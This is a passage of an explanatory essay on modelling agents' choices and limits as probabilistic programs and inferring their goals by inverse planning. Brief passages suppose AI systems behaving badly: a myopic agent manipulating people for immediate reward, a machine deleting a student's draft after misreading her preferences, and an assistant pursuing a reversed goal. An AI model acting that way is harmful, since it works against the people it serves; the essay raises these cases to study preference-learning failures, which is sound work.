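`chooses` assigns each choice to an agent, and `wpp` means "with probability proportional to". `thinks` sets up Zoe's own model of Ali, which memo keeps separate from the real Ali. In the line where Zoe chooses, `Ali.bar` is where she imagines him, and `E` averages over her uncertainty. In the last line, `Ali.bar` is where he really goes, which can be different. If Zoe had his habits backwards, she would usually go to the second bar, and her chance of meeting him would fall to 48%.

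If the programmer leaves out the `E`, memo's compiler reports an error before the program runs, because an agent must know the value of any expression that sets the probabilities of its choice. Zoe can work out an average from her own beliefs, but she doesn't know `Ali.bar`. MIT's *memo Helps Researchers Model How Minds Think About Other Minds* compares the error message to a warning about dividing by zero.

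The programmer can make the rejected line legal by replacing the `thinks` block with `Zoe: knows(Ali.bar)`. The program then describes a Zoe who has seen Ali post his location online, and her chance of meeting him really is over 99.9%. WebPPL's answer was right for this Zoe, but the WebPPL code didn't specify which Zoe the modeller meant.

The compiler can't check whether the program describes Ali's habits accurately or whether Zoe would prefer to avoid him. The compiler's rules also reflect its designers' view of what minds can do. Chandra and colleagues note that relaxing the knowledge rule would turn memo into a language for describing omniscient agents.

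### When an action counts as evidence

An agent's action can also be evidence about something that happened before it. Consider an agent that decides whether to back up a disk, which is failing with probability 0.2. Losing a disk without a backup costs 100, replacing one that has a backup costs 20, and making the backup costs 1. The modeller has old logs from technicians, who could hear a failing disk rattle. They made backups on 90% of the days when the disk was failing and on 10% of other days. The modeller uses these habits to generate the agent's actions:

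```
var value = function(action) {
  return expectation(Infer({ model() {
    var failing = flip(0.2);
    var backup = flip(failing ? 0.9 : 0.1);
    condition(backup === action);
    var loss = failing ? (backup ? 20 : 100) : 0;
    return -loss - (backup ? 1 : 0);
  }}));
};
```

Conditioning on a backup raises the probability of a failing disk to 0.18/(0.18 + 0.08), or 69%. Conditioning on no backup lowers it to 0.02/(0.02 + 0.72), or 2.7%. The program therefore assigns a value of −14.8 to a backup and −2.7 to no backup, so the agent doesn't back up the disk.

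Replacing the line that generates `backup` with `var backup = action;` makes the program set the action directly instead of inferring what might have caused it. This is called intervening. The disk is then failing with probability 0.2 whatever the agent does. A backup is worth −0.2 × 20 − 1 = −5 and no backup is worth −0.2 × 100 = −20, so the agent makes the backup.

Tom's program avoids this problem because `uniformDraw` picks his restaurant independently of everything else. The problem arises when a modeller replaces that line with habits learned from data, and those habits depend on something that also affects the outcome. The online book introduces planning as inference without discussing this. Its source text, which StampyAI includes in a dataset of writing on AI alignment, has a hidden comment at that point that reads "address evidential vs causal decision theory?"

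The comment refers to a long dispute in philosophy. Evidential decision theory recommends the action that would be the best news, while causal decision theory recommends the one with the best effects. They disagree in Newcomb's problem, where a player can take only a closed box or also take a second box containing a thousand dollars. A very reliable predictor has put a million dollars in the closed box only if it predicted that the player would leave the second box. Taking only the closed box is evidence that the million is there, but doesn't cause it to be there. Tolpin and Dobkin cite the problem as a warning that conditioning on future goals can produce irrational behaviour.

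The modeller can fix the backup program without settling that dispute. The technicians' actions were evidence about the disk because the technicians could hear it. The agent can't hear the disk, so the line describing its habits is false. The choice is harder when the connection is real, as when two copies of the same program each have to predict what the other will do. The modeller should then state which calculation the agent uses, because the two may lead to different actions.

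### Testing an agent program

A good first test is a problem that has a known answer and involves chance. When the outcome of every action is certain, the correct and misplaced factors give identical results, so neither Tom's search for pizza nor Alice's walk on dry ground would reveal the error. The Monty Hall puzzle, an exercise in the online book, works well. A contestant picks one of three doors, the host opens another door to reveal a goat, and the contestant can switch to the remaining door. Switching wins the car with probability 2/3. If the car is worth 10 and alpha is 1, a correct softmax agent switches 97% of the time, while an agent with a misplaced factor switches only 67% of the time.

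Next, the modeller should try extreme parameters. At alpha = 0 the agent should choose at random among its listed actions, and at alpha = 100 it should almost always agree with `argMax`. The faulty Monty Hall agent still switches only 67% of the time at alpha = 100. If the modeller makes a bad outcome far worse, the agent should also avoid any action that risks it.

Another extreme case to test is one where the agent has no choice. If Zoe can only go to the first bar, she should meet Ali 55% of the time. The faulty program still gives over 99.9%, by moving Ali to the first bar. Chandra, Ragan-Kelley and Tenenbaum call this kind of bug "perpetration confusion", because the program doesn't keep track of which agent controls which choice.

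In models where agents reason about each other, the number of levels of reasoning is also a parameter. Tolpin and Dobkin simulated two people choosing between two bars, where one was chasing the other, who strongly wanted to avoid them. With each extra level, both people's choices swung more strongly between the bars. A modeller who ran only one level could report a firm preference that would reverse at the next.

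The last test is to look for an impossible success rate. The modeller works out by hand the best average result that any agent with the same information could achieve. The program then returns the outcome from inside the agent's inference, along with the action, to show how well the agent expects to do. Finally, the modeller simulates the chosen actions in the real environment. With alpha at 1, the three faulty programs give these results:

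| Faulty program | Best possible | Agent expects | Agent gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tom's dinner (utility) | 5.3 | 7.1 | 4.0 |
| Zoe's search (chance of meeting) | 55% | over 99.9% | 50.5% |
| Disk backup (utility) | −5 | −2.7 | −20 |

All three agents expect to do better than is possible and do worse than a correct agent would. The simulated results alone would be less revealing, because an ordinary noisy agent could easily score 4.0 or have a meeting rate of 50.5%.

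A modeller may give an agent an impossible expectation on purpose, as when Alice plans for dry ground in the rain and expects never to fall. The test can't distinguish a deliberate misjudgement from an accidental one, so a modeller who wants an overconfident agent should work out beforehand how large a gap to expect.

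## Giving the agent limits and biases

Alice falls in the rain because she believes the ground is dry, so a weather report would correct her mistake. Fred, a smoker in the online book, is harder to explain. He smokes every day, knows the health risks, has learned from several attempts what quitting feels like, and still wants to quit. He has no obvious false belief to correct, so the modeller has to look for the error in how he plans.

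Softmax noise can't produce an error like this. Given two options, a softmax agent picks the better one at least half the time, whatever the value of alpha. If not smoking is better for Fred, even the noisiest agent smokes 30 days in a row with probability (1/2)^30, or about one in a billion. The agent will smoke reliably only if smoking has the higher utility, in which case the model describes someone who doesn't want to quit. Evans and colleagues warn that such a model could predict Fred's behaviour well and still be wrong about what he values.

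Softmax also treats each choice as independent of earlier ones. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022) describes a commuter who takes route A four days running although route B is better. On the fifth morning, a softmax model given the commuter's goal assigns route B the same probability as it did on the first. Laidlaw and Dragan instead draw a whole policy, as Tolpin does, so four mornings on route A are evidence of a policy that favours A. In Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game, this method predicted people's actions far more accurately than softmax did, and about as accurately as a model trained to imitate much larger amounts of human play.

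Their model detects a habit after observing it, but doesn't explain why the commuter prefers route A. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that inferring people's values accurately will require models of bounded rationality that are richer than random noise in their choices. Several such models need only a small change to the planner, and they predict specific errors in advance.

### Rewards that shrink with delay

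Most people would rather have $110 in 31 days than $100 in 30 days. Many of them change their minds when day 30 arrives and they could have the $100 immediately. This is called time inconsistency, and discounting at a constant rate doesn't produce it. If each day of delay multiplies a reward's value by 0.95, the $110 is worth 4.5% more than the $100 both today and on day 30.

Hyperbolic discounting divides a reward at delay d by 1 + kd, where k sets how impatient the agent is. With k = 1 and delays in days, $100 on day 30 is worth 100/31 ≈ 3.23 today and $110 on day 31 is worth 110/32 ≈ 3.44. On day 30 they are worth 100 and 55, so the agent's preference switches to the $100.

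Evans and colleagues add the delay to the two planning equations:

```
C(a; s, d)   ∝  exp(alpha * EU(s, a, d))
EU(s, a, d)  =  U(s, a) / (1 + k*d)  +  E[ EU(s', a', d+1) ]
```

Here s' is the next state and a' is the action that the agent expects to take there. When the agent acts for real, d is 0. The equations still need a rule for predicting a', and Evans and colleagues give two. A *Naive* agent draws a' from C(s', d+1), which assumes that its later self will weigh rewards as it does now. A *Sophisticated* agent draws a' from C(s', 0), because its later self will treat that moment as the present. In code, the difference is one argument:

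```
var expectedUtility = function(state, action, delay) {
  return expectation(Infer({ model() {
    var u = utility(state, action) / (1 + k * delay);
    if (isLast(state)) {
      return u;
    } else {
      var nextState = transition(state, action);
      var imaginedDelay = sophisticated ? 0 : delay + 1;
      var nextMove = sample(act(nextState, imaginedDelay));
      return u + expectedUtility(nextState, nextMove, delay + 1);
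    }
  }}));
};
```

Both agents use `delay + 1` in the last line. The Sophisticated agent lets its later self make the choice but judges the result by its present preferences.

### The donut and the café

Suppose k = 1 and an agent is looking for somewhere to eat. A donut shop three steps away offers a meal worth 6. A café offers one worth 13, and the agent can reach it in five steps by walking past the donut shop or in seven by a route that avoids it. The discounted values change as the agent walks:

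| Position | Donut | Café, short route | Café, long route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 6/4 = 1.5 | 13/6 ≈ 2.17 | 13/8 ≈ 1.63 |
| One step before the donut shop | 6/2 = 3 | 13/4 = 3.25 | |
| At the donut shop's door | 6/1 = 6 | 13/3 ≈ 4.33 | |

The Naive agent values the café by the short route at 2.17 and the donut at 1.5, so it sets out for the café by that route. It still prefers the café one step before the donut shop, but at the door it values the donut at 6 and the café at 4.33, so it stops for a donut. The Sophisticated agent foresees that it would do the same, which makes the short route worth only 1.5. It takes the long route, worth 1.63, and eats at the café.

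The donut's temptation depends on the value of the café's meal. If that meal is worth more than 18, both agents walk past the donut shop. Between 12 and 18, the Sophisticated agent makes the detour and the Naive one gives in to the donut. Below 12, the detour isn't worthwhile, so the Sophisticated agent heads for the donut from the start. The Naive agent still sets out for the café if the meal is worth more than 9.

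An observer who sees only the meal can't tell a Naive agent from one that wanted a donut all along. Evans and colleagues therefore put a second, identical donut shop slightly nearer the start. Their Naive agent passes the nearer shop and stops at the farther one, which a consistent planner without noise would never do.

These results assume a high alpha. With alpha at 1, the Sophisticated agent takes the long route on only slightly more than half of its walks. Discounting shrinks the differences between distant rewards, so at the same alpha an agent chooses much more randomly between distant options than between immediate ones.

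### Two kinds of short-sightedness

A discounting agent still has to plan all the way to the end. The online book also describes agents that save computing time by planning less. A *reward-myopic* agent acts as if time will run out after a fixed number of steps, called the bound, and makes a new plan with the same bound at every step. The book leaves the code as an exercise. If the planner tracks both `timeLeft` and `delay`, the only change needed is to the test that ends the recursion:

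```
if (timeLeft === 1 || delay + 1 === bound) {
  return u;
}
```

This can stop an agent from exploring, as in the earlier choice between chocolate (worth 10) and an unknown option (a 0.3 chance of champagne worth 20, so 6 on average). After trying the unknown option, the agent knows which is better and averages 0.3 × 20 + 0.7 × 10 = 13 a turn. Over two turns, trying it gives 6 + 13 = 19, compared with 20 for chocolate, and over three turns it gives 32, compared with 30. An agent with a bound of 2 therefore never tries the unknown option, even with a thousand turns left.

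Noise can make up for this. With a bound of 1 and alpha at 1, the agent tries the unknown option by mistake on 1.8% of turns, so it has an 84% chance of trying it at least once within 100 turns. The book tests a noisy agent with a bound of 1 on two options with random payouts, and over 100 turns the agent's average reward comes close to that of the better option. Raising alpha to make such an agent more reliable may also stop it from learning.

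Hyperbolic discounting affects exploration differently. With k = 1, trying the unknown option now is worth 6 + 13/2 = 12.5 over the next two turns. Having chocolate now and trying the unknown option next turn is worth 10 + 6/2 = 13, and later turns are the same under both plans. With ten turns left and a high alpha, the Naive agent has chocolate and plans to explore next turn. Next turn, it makes the same calculation and puts exploring off again. It does this for six turns, then decides that too little time remains and never explores. The Sophisticated agent has chocolate once and explores on the second turn, because it foresees that putting exploration off again would delay it by three turns.

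An *update-myopic* agent counts all future rewards but assumes that it will stop learning after a fixed number of steps. The planner's imagined belief updates then ignore any observation beyond the bound:

```
var updateBelief = function(belief, action, seen, delay) {
  return Infer({ model() {
    var nextState = transition(sample(belief), action);
    condition(delay >= bound || look(nextState) === seen);
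    return nextState;
  }});
};
```

With a bound of 1, this agent tries the unknown option on the first turn, as an optimal planner would, because a single try reveals everything. It does badly when useful information is further away. In one of the book's examples, an agent knows of a restaurant of quality 3. Two others, of quality 5 and quality 0, are side by side some distance away, and the agent would have to walk up to them to see which is which. An optimal planner would do so, but an update-myopic agent with a small bound assumes that it would have to pick between the two blindly, for an average of 2.5, so it may settle for the restaurant it knows. The book cites a 2013 study in which myopic updating fitted people's choices well in games where the options give random rewards.

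Some safety researchers want machines to be myopic. In an overview on the forum LessWrong, Dakara and abramdemski list reduced instrumental incentives among the properties of myopic agents. An instrumental incentive is a reason to acquire something, such as money or control, because it will be useful later. A reward-myopic agent with a bound of 1 has no such incentive because it gives later rewards no weight. But it also has no reason to use a turn to ask its user a question, and it may still manipulate people if doing so brings an immediate reward.

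### The cost of leaving a default

Another account of limited rationality starts from what the agent would do without thinking. The agent has a default policy q and pays a cost for departing from it. Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar (2021), in *Inverse Decision Modeling*, measure the departure by relative entropy, which is the average of log(p/q) under the agent's actual policy p. For a single choice, the agent picks p to maximise

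```
sum over a of  p(a) * EU(a)  -  (1/alpha) * p(a) * log(p(a) / q(a))
```

where the probabilities must add up to 1. At the maximum, shifting a little probability from one action to another must gain nothing, so EU(a) − (1/alpha) × log(p(a)/q(a)) has to be equal for all actions. Rearranging gives p(a) ∝ q(a) × e^(alpha·EU(a)). If the default treats all actions equally, this is softmax choice.

This derivation offers a third interpretation of Tom's noisy choices, which Evans and colleagues treat as error and Tolpin and Dobkin treat as taste. *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) attributes the derivation to work by Ortega and Braun from 2013. In this interpretation, the agent starts out indifferent and has limited energy for finding out which actions are good, and softmax is the best policy it can reach with that energy.

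A non-uniform default can produce the predictable errors that plain softmax can't. Suppose habit alone would make Tom eat Italian 95% of the time. The programmer replaces `uniformDraw` with a draw with these odds and leaves the factor unchanged. With alpha at 1, the Italian restaurant gets weight 0.95 × 24.5 ≈ 23.3 and the French one gets 0.05 × 200.3 ≈ 10.0, so Tom eats Italian 70% of the time although he prefers French. If all the utilities double, he eats French 78% of the time, because the larger difference in utility outweighs the habit.

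Jarrett and colleagues apply similar penalties to the agent's beliefs. One of their parameters shifts beliefs about how the world works towards favourable possibilities, and a negative value makes the agent pessimistic. The parameter uses the same exponential weighting that a misplaced factor accidentally applied to Tom's meals, but here the bias is deliberate. They present these parameters as an "as-if" description of behaviour and don't claim that a doctor's brain, for example, works this way.

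### Running out of effort

In all these softmax rules, an action's probability depends on how good the action is, not on how hard that is to work out. *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (Jacob, Gupta and Andreas, 2023) gives the example of an agent that prefers an orange star to a blue one. The agent goes to the orange star when the path to it is easy to find. In a maze where that path is just as long but harder to find, it settles for the blue star. The values of the two stars haven't changed, so softmax can't explain the difference.

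Their alternative gives the agent a search budget. In their maze example, the agent looks a limited number of moves ahead and uses a rule of thumb to judge the positions at the edge of its search. This is like a reward-myopic planner that guesses what lies beyond its bound. The budget can vary from one decision to the next, so the program draws it at random. A modeller can test many budgets cheaply, since a search to depth 20 has already passed through depths 1, 2, 5 and 10. (Gen, another PPL, has also been the basis for a planner with a limited search.)

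Jacob and colleagues first simulated five agents with those depths. Their budget model predicted 44% of the agents' next moves in new positions, compared with 20% for softmax, and recovered the depths almost perfectly. The softmax model's noise parameter did not differ significantly between an agent that looked one move ahead and one that looked twenty. But the simulated agents followed the budget model exactly, so this result shows only that the method works when its assumptions are true.

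The evidence from people is more mixed. In human chess games, the budget model predicted 44.2% of moves. A rival model predicted 43.8% by keeping the amount of search fixed and varying how strongly players relied on the moves people usually make, which is close to the default-policy account. The inferred budgets are more informative, because they rose with the player's rating, the opponent's rating and the time allowed per move, as we would expect if they measure how much a player thinks.

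In a game where one person describes a colour so that a partner can pick it out, the budget was the number of steps of reasoning about the partner. The budget model did slightly better than softmax when Jacob and colleagues grouped players by skill (84.0% against 83.9%) and slightly worse when they grouped rounds of the game by difficulty (82.7% against 83.5%).

### Telling the limits apart

| Account | Edit to the planner | Behaviour to look for |
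|---|---|---|
| Softmax noise | `alpha` | Scattered errors that fade as the stakes rise |
| Hyperbolic discounting | Divide utility by 1 + kd | Preferences that reverse as a reward gets near |
| Sophisticated planning | Imagined self gets delay 0 | Paying or making a detour to avoid temptation |
| Reward-myopic planning | Stop after a few steps | No deliberate exploring if it pays off only after the bound |
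| Update-myopic planning | Stop learning after a few steps | Exploring nearby but ignoring distant information |
| Cost of leaving a default | Starting odds of each action | A bad habit that gives way when the stakes rise |
| Limited effort | Search budget | More errors when the same reward is harder to find |

Raising the stakes distinguishes several of these limits and biases. If every utility in the donut example is ten times larger, the Naive agent at the door compares 60 with 43.3 and still stops. The same change would almost eliminate Tom's Italian habit. The test is less clear for limited effort, because people may think harder when more is at stake, as the chess players seem to do against strong opponents.

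Offering a commitment should separate Naive from Sophisticated agents. The Sophisticated agent would give up as much as 2.17 − 1.63 = 0.54 units of present utility to have the donut shop closed before it sets out, while the Naive agent would give up nothing. In experiments, people rarely give up much to have their options reduced. This could mean that most people are Naive, but a perfectly patient agent with poor foresight would behave the same way. Suppose the variance of its forecast error is proportional to the delay d, and its prior mean is zero. By Bayes' rule, it should then divide each forecast by 1 + kd, where k is the error variance per step divided by the variance of its prior. Its choices look hyperbolic on average, but it does not want to bind its later self, because that self will know more than it does now.

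A modeller may be fairly sure which kind of limit a person has without knowing its exact size. According to *Human irrationality* (2021), a model with the right kind of bias but the wrong parameter often infers a person's goals much better than softmax. For someone like Fred, a discounting model with a rough guess at k could therefore be a better starting point than a softmax model with a carefully tuned alpha.

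## Inferring an agent's goals from its behaviour

A planning program takes an agent's utilities, beliefs and biases and returns a probability for each action. Bayes' rule lets an observer work backwards from the agent's actions to the utilities, beliefs and biases that probably produced them. Cognitive scientists call this Bayesian inverse planning, and machine learning researchers usually call it inverse reinforcement learning.

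Suppose an observer knows that one restaurant has an expected utility of 5.3 for Tom and the other 3.2, but doesn't know which is which. Tom may also have a habit that, on its own, would take him to the Italian restaurant 95% of the time.

```
var tom = function(favourite, habit) {
  return Infer({ model() {
    var restaurant = flip(habit ? 0.95 : 0.5) ? 'italian' : 'french';
    factor(restaurant === favourite ? 5.3 : 3.2);
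    return restaurant;
  }});
};
Infer({ model() {
  var favourite = uniformDraw(['italian', 'french']);
  var habit = flip(0.5);
  map(function(dinner) {
    observe(tom(favourite, habit), dinner);
  }, dinners);
  return favourite;
}});
```

The outer program draws a possible Tom, and `tom` works out how he would choose. For each dinner, `observe` multiplies the weight of the run by the probability that this Tom would have made that choice. If Tom eats Italian five nights in a row, the four possible Toms get these weights:

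| Possible Tom | Chance of eating Italian | Weight after five Italian dinners |
|---|---|---|
| Prefers Italian, has the habit | 99.4% | 0.97 |
| Prefers Italian, no habit | 89% | 0.56 |
| Prefers French, has the habit | 70% | 0.17 |
| Prefers French, no habit | 11% | 0.00002 |

The probability that Tom prefers French is 0.17 divided by the total of 1.70, or about 10%. An observer who left habits out of the program would put it at about one in 36,000.

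A single dinner at higher stakes would help separate a habit from a preference much more than another five ordinary dinners, which would help little. Suppose that on the sixth night all the utilities double and Tom eats French. He would do this 78% of the time if he preferred French and had the habit, but at most 1.5% of the time if he preferred Italian. The probability that he prefers French rises from 10% to over 93%.

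The general formula has the same parts. If θ stands for everything the observer doesn't know about the agent, then

```
P(θ | actions)  ∝  P(θ) * P(a0 | s0, b0, θ) * P(a1 | s1, b1, θ) * ...
```

where a, s and b are the agent's action, state and belief at each step. P(θ) is the prior, and each of the other terms is the softmax probability that `act` already computes. In the 2016 paper by Evans and colleagues, θ contains the utilities, the starting belief, the noise alpha, the discount rate k, and whether the agent is Naive, Sophisticated or not a discounter at all. They gave each of these a uniform prior over a limited range, replaced the continuous ones with a grid of values, and enumerated every combination.

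### The procrastinator

A chapter of the online book applies the formula to an agent that leaves a task until the last minute. The work costs 1. The reward comes one step after the work and shrinks by 0.1 for every step the agent waits. With a deadline of ten steps, the agent does the work at its last chance. The observer knows the costs and must infer the reward (eight possible values from 0.5 to 8), alpha (0.1 to 1,000) and k.

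The book compares two models. The *optimal* model fixes k at 0, which leaves 40 possible agents. The *possibly discounting* model also allows k to be 0.5, 1, 2 or 4, which gives 200 possible agents, and assumes that any agent that discounts is Naive.

If k is 0 and the reward is 4, working now is worth 3 and working tomorrow is worth 2.9, so an agent with little noise starts at once. Under the optimal model, repeated waiting therefore suggests that the reward is too small to justify the work. With two days left, the model gives a probability of only 0.005 that the agent will do the work at the last minute.

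The same delay is unsurprising if the agent discounts. If k is 2 and the reward is 4, starting now is worth −1 + 4/3 ≈ 0.33, while starting tomorrow looks better at −1/3 + 3.9/5 ≈ 0.45. The Naive agent makes the same comparison the next day and waits again. By its last chance the reward has shrunk to 3.2, but working is still worth −1 + 3.2/3 ≈ 0.07 and not working is worth nothing, so it works. The possibly discounting model gives last-minute work a probability of only about 0.2, because the agent might still be an optimal one that doesn't care about the task, or might discount so steeply that it never starts.

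When the agent does the work, the estimated reward under the optimal model rises well above the cost, and the estimated noise becomes extremely high, because a less noisy agent would not have passed up a good option so many times. Under the possibly discounting model, the estimated reward also rises, but the estimated noise barely changes. An observer who had found the two models equally credible until then should now favour the possibly discounting model by 0.2 to 0.005, or 40 to 1.

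The same chapter considers an agent that picks chocolate over an unknown option with a 0.3 chance of champagne worth 20. An agent that plans optimally over n turns would choose chocolate first only if chocolate is worth at least 6n/(0.3n + 0.7), which is 9.2 for two turns and 16.2 for ten. An observer who assumes optimal planning must conclude that, among agents who make this choice, those with more turns left like chocolate more. If the agent might instead be reward-myopic with a bound of 1, any value above 6 explains the choice, however many turns remain.

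### Comparing the program with people

Evans and colleagues compared their program's inferences with those of people. Participants saw a map with a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a donut chain, and the route an agent took. On the "Naive" route, the agent passes the nearer donut shop, heads for the café and ends up in the farther donut shop. On the "Sophisticated" route, it takes a long way round to the café.

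In the first experiment, 120 people in two groups rated four explanations of one route on a scale from 1 to 3. The explanations were the most common ones from a pilot study in which people wrote their own. Giving in to temptation got the highest average rating for the Naive route, and avoiding temptation did for the Sophisticated one. Both were rated above a wish for variety or a simple liking for donuts or long walks. However, everyone had already seen the agent go straight to the café on two earlier trips, and knew that its beliefs about the restaurants were accurate. This ruled out false beliefs as an explanation and made a simple liking for donuts less plausible.

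The second experiment removed these hints. Thirty-one people explained the Naive route in their own words and 40 explained the Sophisticated one, this time with the noodle shop closed. Some thought that the agent hadn't known about the nearer donut shop, or had set out for noodles and found the shop shut. Evans and colleagues sorted the answers into temptation, false belief, preference and "other". The program and the participants had the same top three explanations, but this is a weak test because there were only three named categories. Both also ranked temptation below false beliefs and preferences, which is more telling.

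The program ranks temptation lower because few settings of the utilities produce the Naive route. With a donut worth 6 and k = 1, for example, the café's meal must be worth between 9 and 18. If the observer's prior spreads that value evenly from 0 to 36, three quarters of the prior falls outside this range. Bayes' rule gives less probability to an explanation that fits the behaviour only for a narrow range of values, without any separate rule in favour of simple explanations.

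In the third experiment, 50 people saw three trips by one agent. It ate donuts twice and went to the café once, by the long route. Of the participants, 54% judged that the agent preferred the café. The program gave this a probability of 0.59, which rose when the prior made high noise less likely. A version without discounting inferred a preference for donuts and could explain the café trip only as noise.

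The match between 54% and 0.59 is weaker evidence than it seems. The paper reports a 95% margin of error of 7 points for the 54%, but if 50 people each gave one answer, 7 points is the standard error and the margin is about 14, which makes the result compatible with an even split. The two figures also measure different things. If every participant had been 59% confident in the café and had named the likelier option, all of them would have chosen it. The experiment still shows that many people don't simply count choices, since that rule would have led almost everyone to choose donuts.

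Nobody could check whether these answers were right, because the agent in the maps was fictional and had no true preference. The program's agreement with the participants shows that it reaches conclusions people find natural in simple, familiar situations. Evans and colleagues said that later work should prioritise finding a standard other than human judgement.

### When several explanations fit

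Some observations are not enough to determine what an agent wants, however carefully the observer reasons. An agent that took the Sophisticated route when the noodle shop was closed may have been avoiding donuts, or it may have wanted noodles and not known about the closure. If it knew, the observer can't infer from the route how much it likes noodles. The posterior includes both explanations, and in it a high utility for noodles is correlated with a belief that the shop was open.

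Adding biases to the prior usually makes an agent's goals harder to infer, because each bias is another possible explanation for the same actions. A draft paragraph hidden in the source of the book's chapter acknowledges this, but argues that for some problems an observer can do no better than rule out the preferences that don't fit and stay uncertain about the rest. If a machine will act on the inferred goal, 60% confidence in the right goal may well be safer than near-certainty in the wrong one.

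Choosing which decisions to observe can also help. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) analyses yes-or-no decisions made with incomplete information, and finds that harder decisions reveal more about people's preferences. For example, technicians might have to decide whether to back up disks, at a cost of 1 per backup. If they can always hear that a disk is failing, they back up exactly the failing ones, whether the data is worth 2 or 2 million. If they have only a rough estimate of the risk, their choices reveal how they weigh the loss of data against the cost of a backup. A technician who makes a backup at a 2% risk but not at 1% must think that backing up a failing disk saves between 50 and 100 times what it costs. The paper also proves that uncertain decisions can identify the exact trade-off even when the person isn't an optimal decision-maker.

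A bias can be informative too, if the observer knows about it. *Human irrationality* gives an example with two rewards of different sizes and a dangerous hole. A rational person moves away from the hole whichever reward is larger, so an observer learns nothing about which one they prefer. An optimistic person takes the risk and heads for the larger reward.

### Simplicity and the reversed goal

All these inferences rely on a short list of ways an agent might plan. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, examine inference without such a list. They describe a person as a reward function R and a planner p, which turns R into a policy and contains all the person's rationality and biases. The observer wants to recover R and already knows the whole policy, so further observation can't help.

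Any reward function will fit, because some planner ignores its input and always returns the observed policy. If Tom always eats French, three odd explanations work perfectly:

- Tom wants nothing, and his planner sends him to the French restaurant regardless.
- Tom's only goal is to do exactly what he does, and he plans well.
- Tom's only goal is to avoid doing what he does, and he always picks the worst action.

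The usual remedy is Occam's razor, which favours the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces it. Any explanation must generate the policy, so its program can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy. Each of the three odd explanations adds only a few instructions to that program, so its length is close to the minimum. A prior that favours short programs therefore can't exclude them.

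Even if an observer excluded all three, a reversed version of the sensible explanation would remain. In the line `factor(alpha * expectedUtility(restaurant))`, changing the sign of both alpha and every utility leaves the product, and therefore every choice, the same. The reversed program describes a Tom who hates good meals but is bad at avoiding them, rather than one who likes them and usually gets them. The two programs are almost equally long, but an assistant that accepted the reversed one would try to get Tom the worst meals available.

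Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the sensible explanation of a real person is much longer than the odd ones. It would have to specify, for example, why irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. This part is a conjecture, and critics object that a sensible account of someone's goals and biases may be long and still be the shortest way to generate their behaviour. They also argue that the same reasoning seems to undermine physics, where a single "law" that lists every event would fit all the data.

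The comparison with physics does weaken the conjecture. But a physicist can test a proposed law by setting up new starting conditions, while an observer can't give a person new values and watch what changes. People who only want to predict Tom's dinners can ignore the problem, because all the explanations predict the same dinners. *Preferences as an instinctive stance*, an Alignment Forum post, distinguishes prediction from the aim of an assistant, which attributes preferences to someone in order to satisfy them. The assistant therefore needs to know which part of the explanation is the goal.

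The theorem doesn't apply to the probabilistic programs because they assume more than simplicity. In the procrastination example, every possible value of alpha is positive, so the agent can't be trying to fail. The utility function covers only the work and its reward, so it can't include a desire to do whatever the agent does. Armstrong and Mindermann call these *normative assumptions*, and their theorem shows that no amount of behaviour can confirm them. A critic can find the prior on alpha in the program and dispute it, which supports the claim that the programs are transparent. People must share assumptions of this kind to agree about one another's goals at all, and this may explain why the participants in the 2016 experiments agreed with the program as often as they did.

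Those shared assumptions have limits. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and another in which the order of the questions changed people's answers about their own values. The modeller also has to decide what "preference" means. *What are biases anyway*, another forum post, distinguishes between preferences as revealed by actions, as stated, and as inner judgements. Fred smokes but says he wants to quit, so his revealed and stated preferences conflict. A program can treat his statement as one more observation, but the modeller then has to specify how accurately people report what they want.

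### When the true explanation is missing

Bayes' rule divides all the probability among the explanations in the prior, even if none of them is true, a problem statisticians call misspecification. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) gives the example of a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and still misses the deadline. The student misjudged how long the work would take, but an observer whose model includes only one bias, hyperbolic discounting, might infer that the student enjoys writing late at night. A machine that believed this could delete the draft so that the student could enjoy writing it again.

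The procrastination program has a similar gap, because it assumes that the work costs the same every day. Suppose instead that each day's cost is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, that the reward is 1 whenever the work gets done, and that the person has no bias. With ten days left, she should do the work only if that day's cost is below 0.15, because a cheaper day will probably come. With two days left, her threshold is 0.5. About 6% of the time she reaches the last day with the work still undone, and then does it whatever it costs. If she did, the program would probably infer that she is a Naive discounter. The poor fit of the optimal model could at least be noticed, because an event happened that the model had rated at one in 200, but the discounting model would fit her behaviour too well for the mistake to show.

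The exact form of the noise is a less obvious source of error, because different models of noisy rationality can imply different values for the same prize. Suppose people can take a prize or wait, where waiting earns nothing and ends the game half the time, and they take the prize at the first opportunity in 65% of games. With alpha at 1, the online book's version of softmax implies that the prize is worth 1 to them. A softmax rule that chooses a whole policy at once implies log(0.65/0.35) ≈ 0.62, and the reinforcement learning method that rewards randomness implies about 1.67. All three fit the 65% exactly, so observing more first moves would not help to choose between them. Observing second moves would help, because an agent that has chosen a whole policy always waits again if it has waited once, while agents following the other two rules often take the prize.

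### Learning the biases from data

Any list of biases may be incomplete, so an alternative is to learn the planner itself from behaviour. Shah and colleagues tested this with a neural network that takes a map and a set of rewards and returns a policy. Its structure is modelled on the step-by-step calculation of an exact planner, but training can change the details, so in principle it can learn a bias that nobody has named.

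Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem still applies, so the method needs assumptions. Shah and colleagues assume that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. This alone doesn't exclude the reversed goal, since someone could be planning to fail on every task. They therefore add one of two further assumptions:

- The observer knows the person's rewards on some tasks. The network first learns to plan like the person on those tasks. The observer then freezes it and adjusts the rewards on the other tasks until its predictions match the person's behaviour.
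- The person is close to optimal. The training then pulls the network towards optimal planning while it learns the planner and the rewards together.

One way to make people's rewards known is to pay them to reach a stated goal, which lets researchers set the rewards almost as a physicist sets starting conditions. But the biases people show in these tasks may not carry over to the tasks that matter. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that people probably have different biases in different kinds of task. For example, someone who plans well in a paid maze may still put off seeing a doctor.

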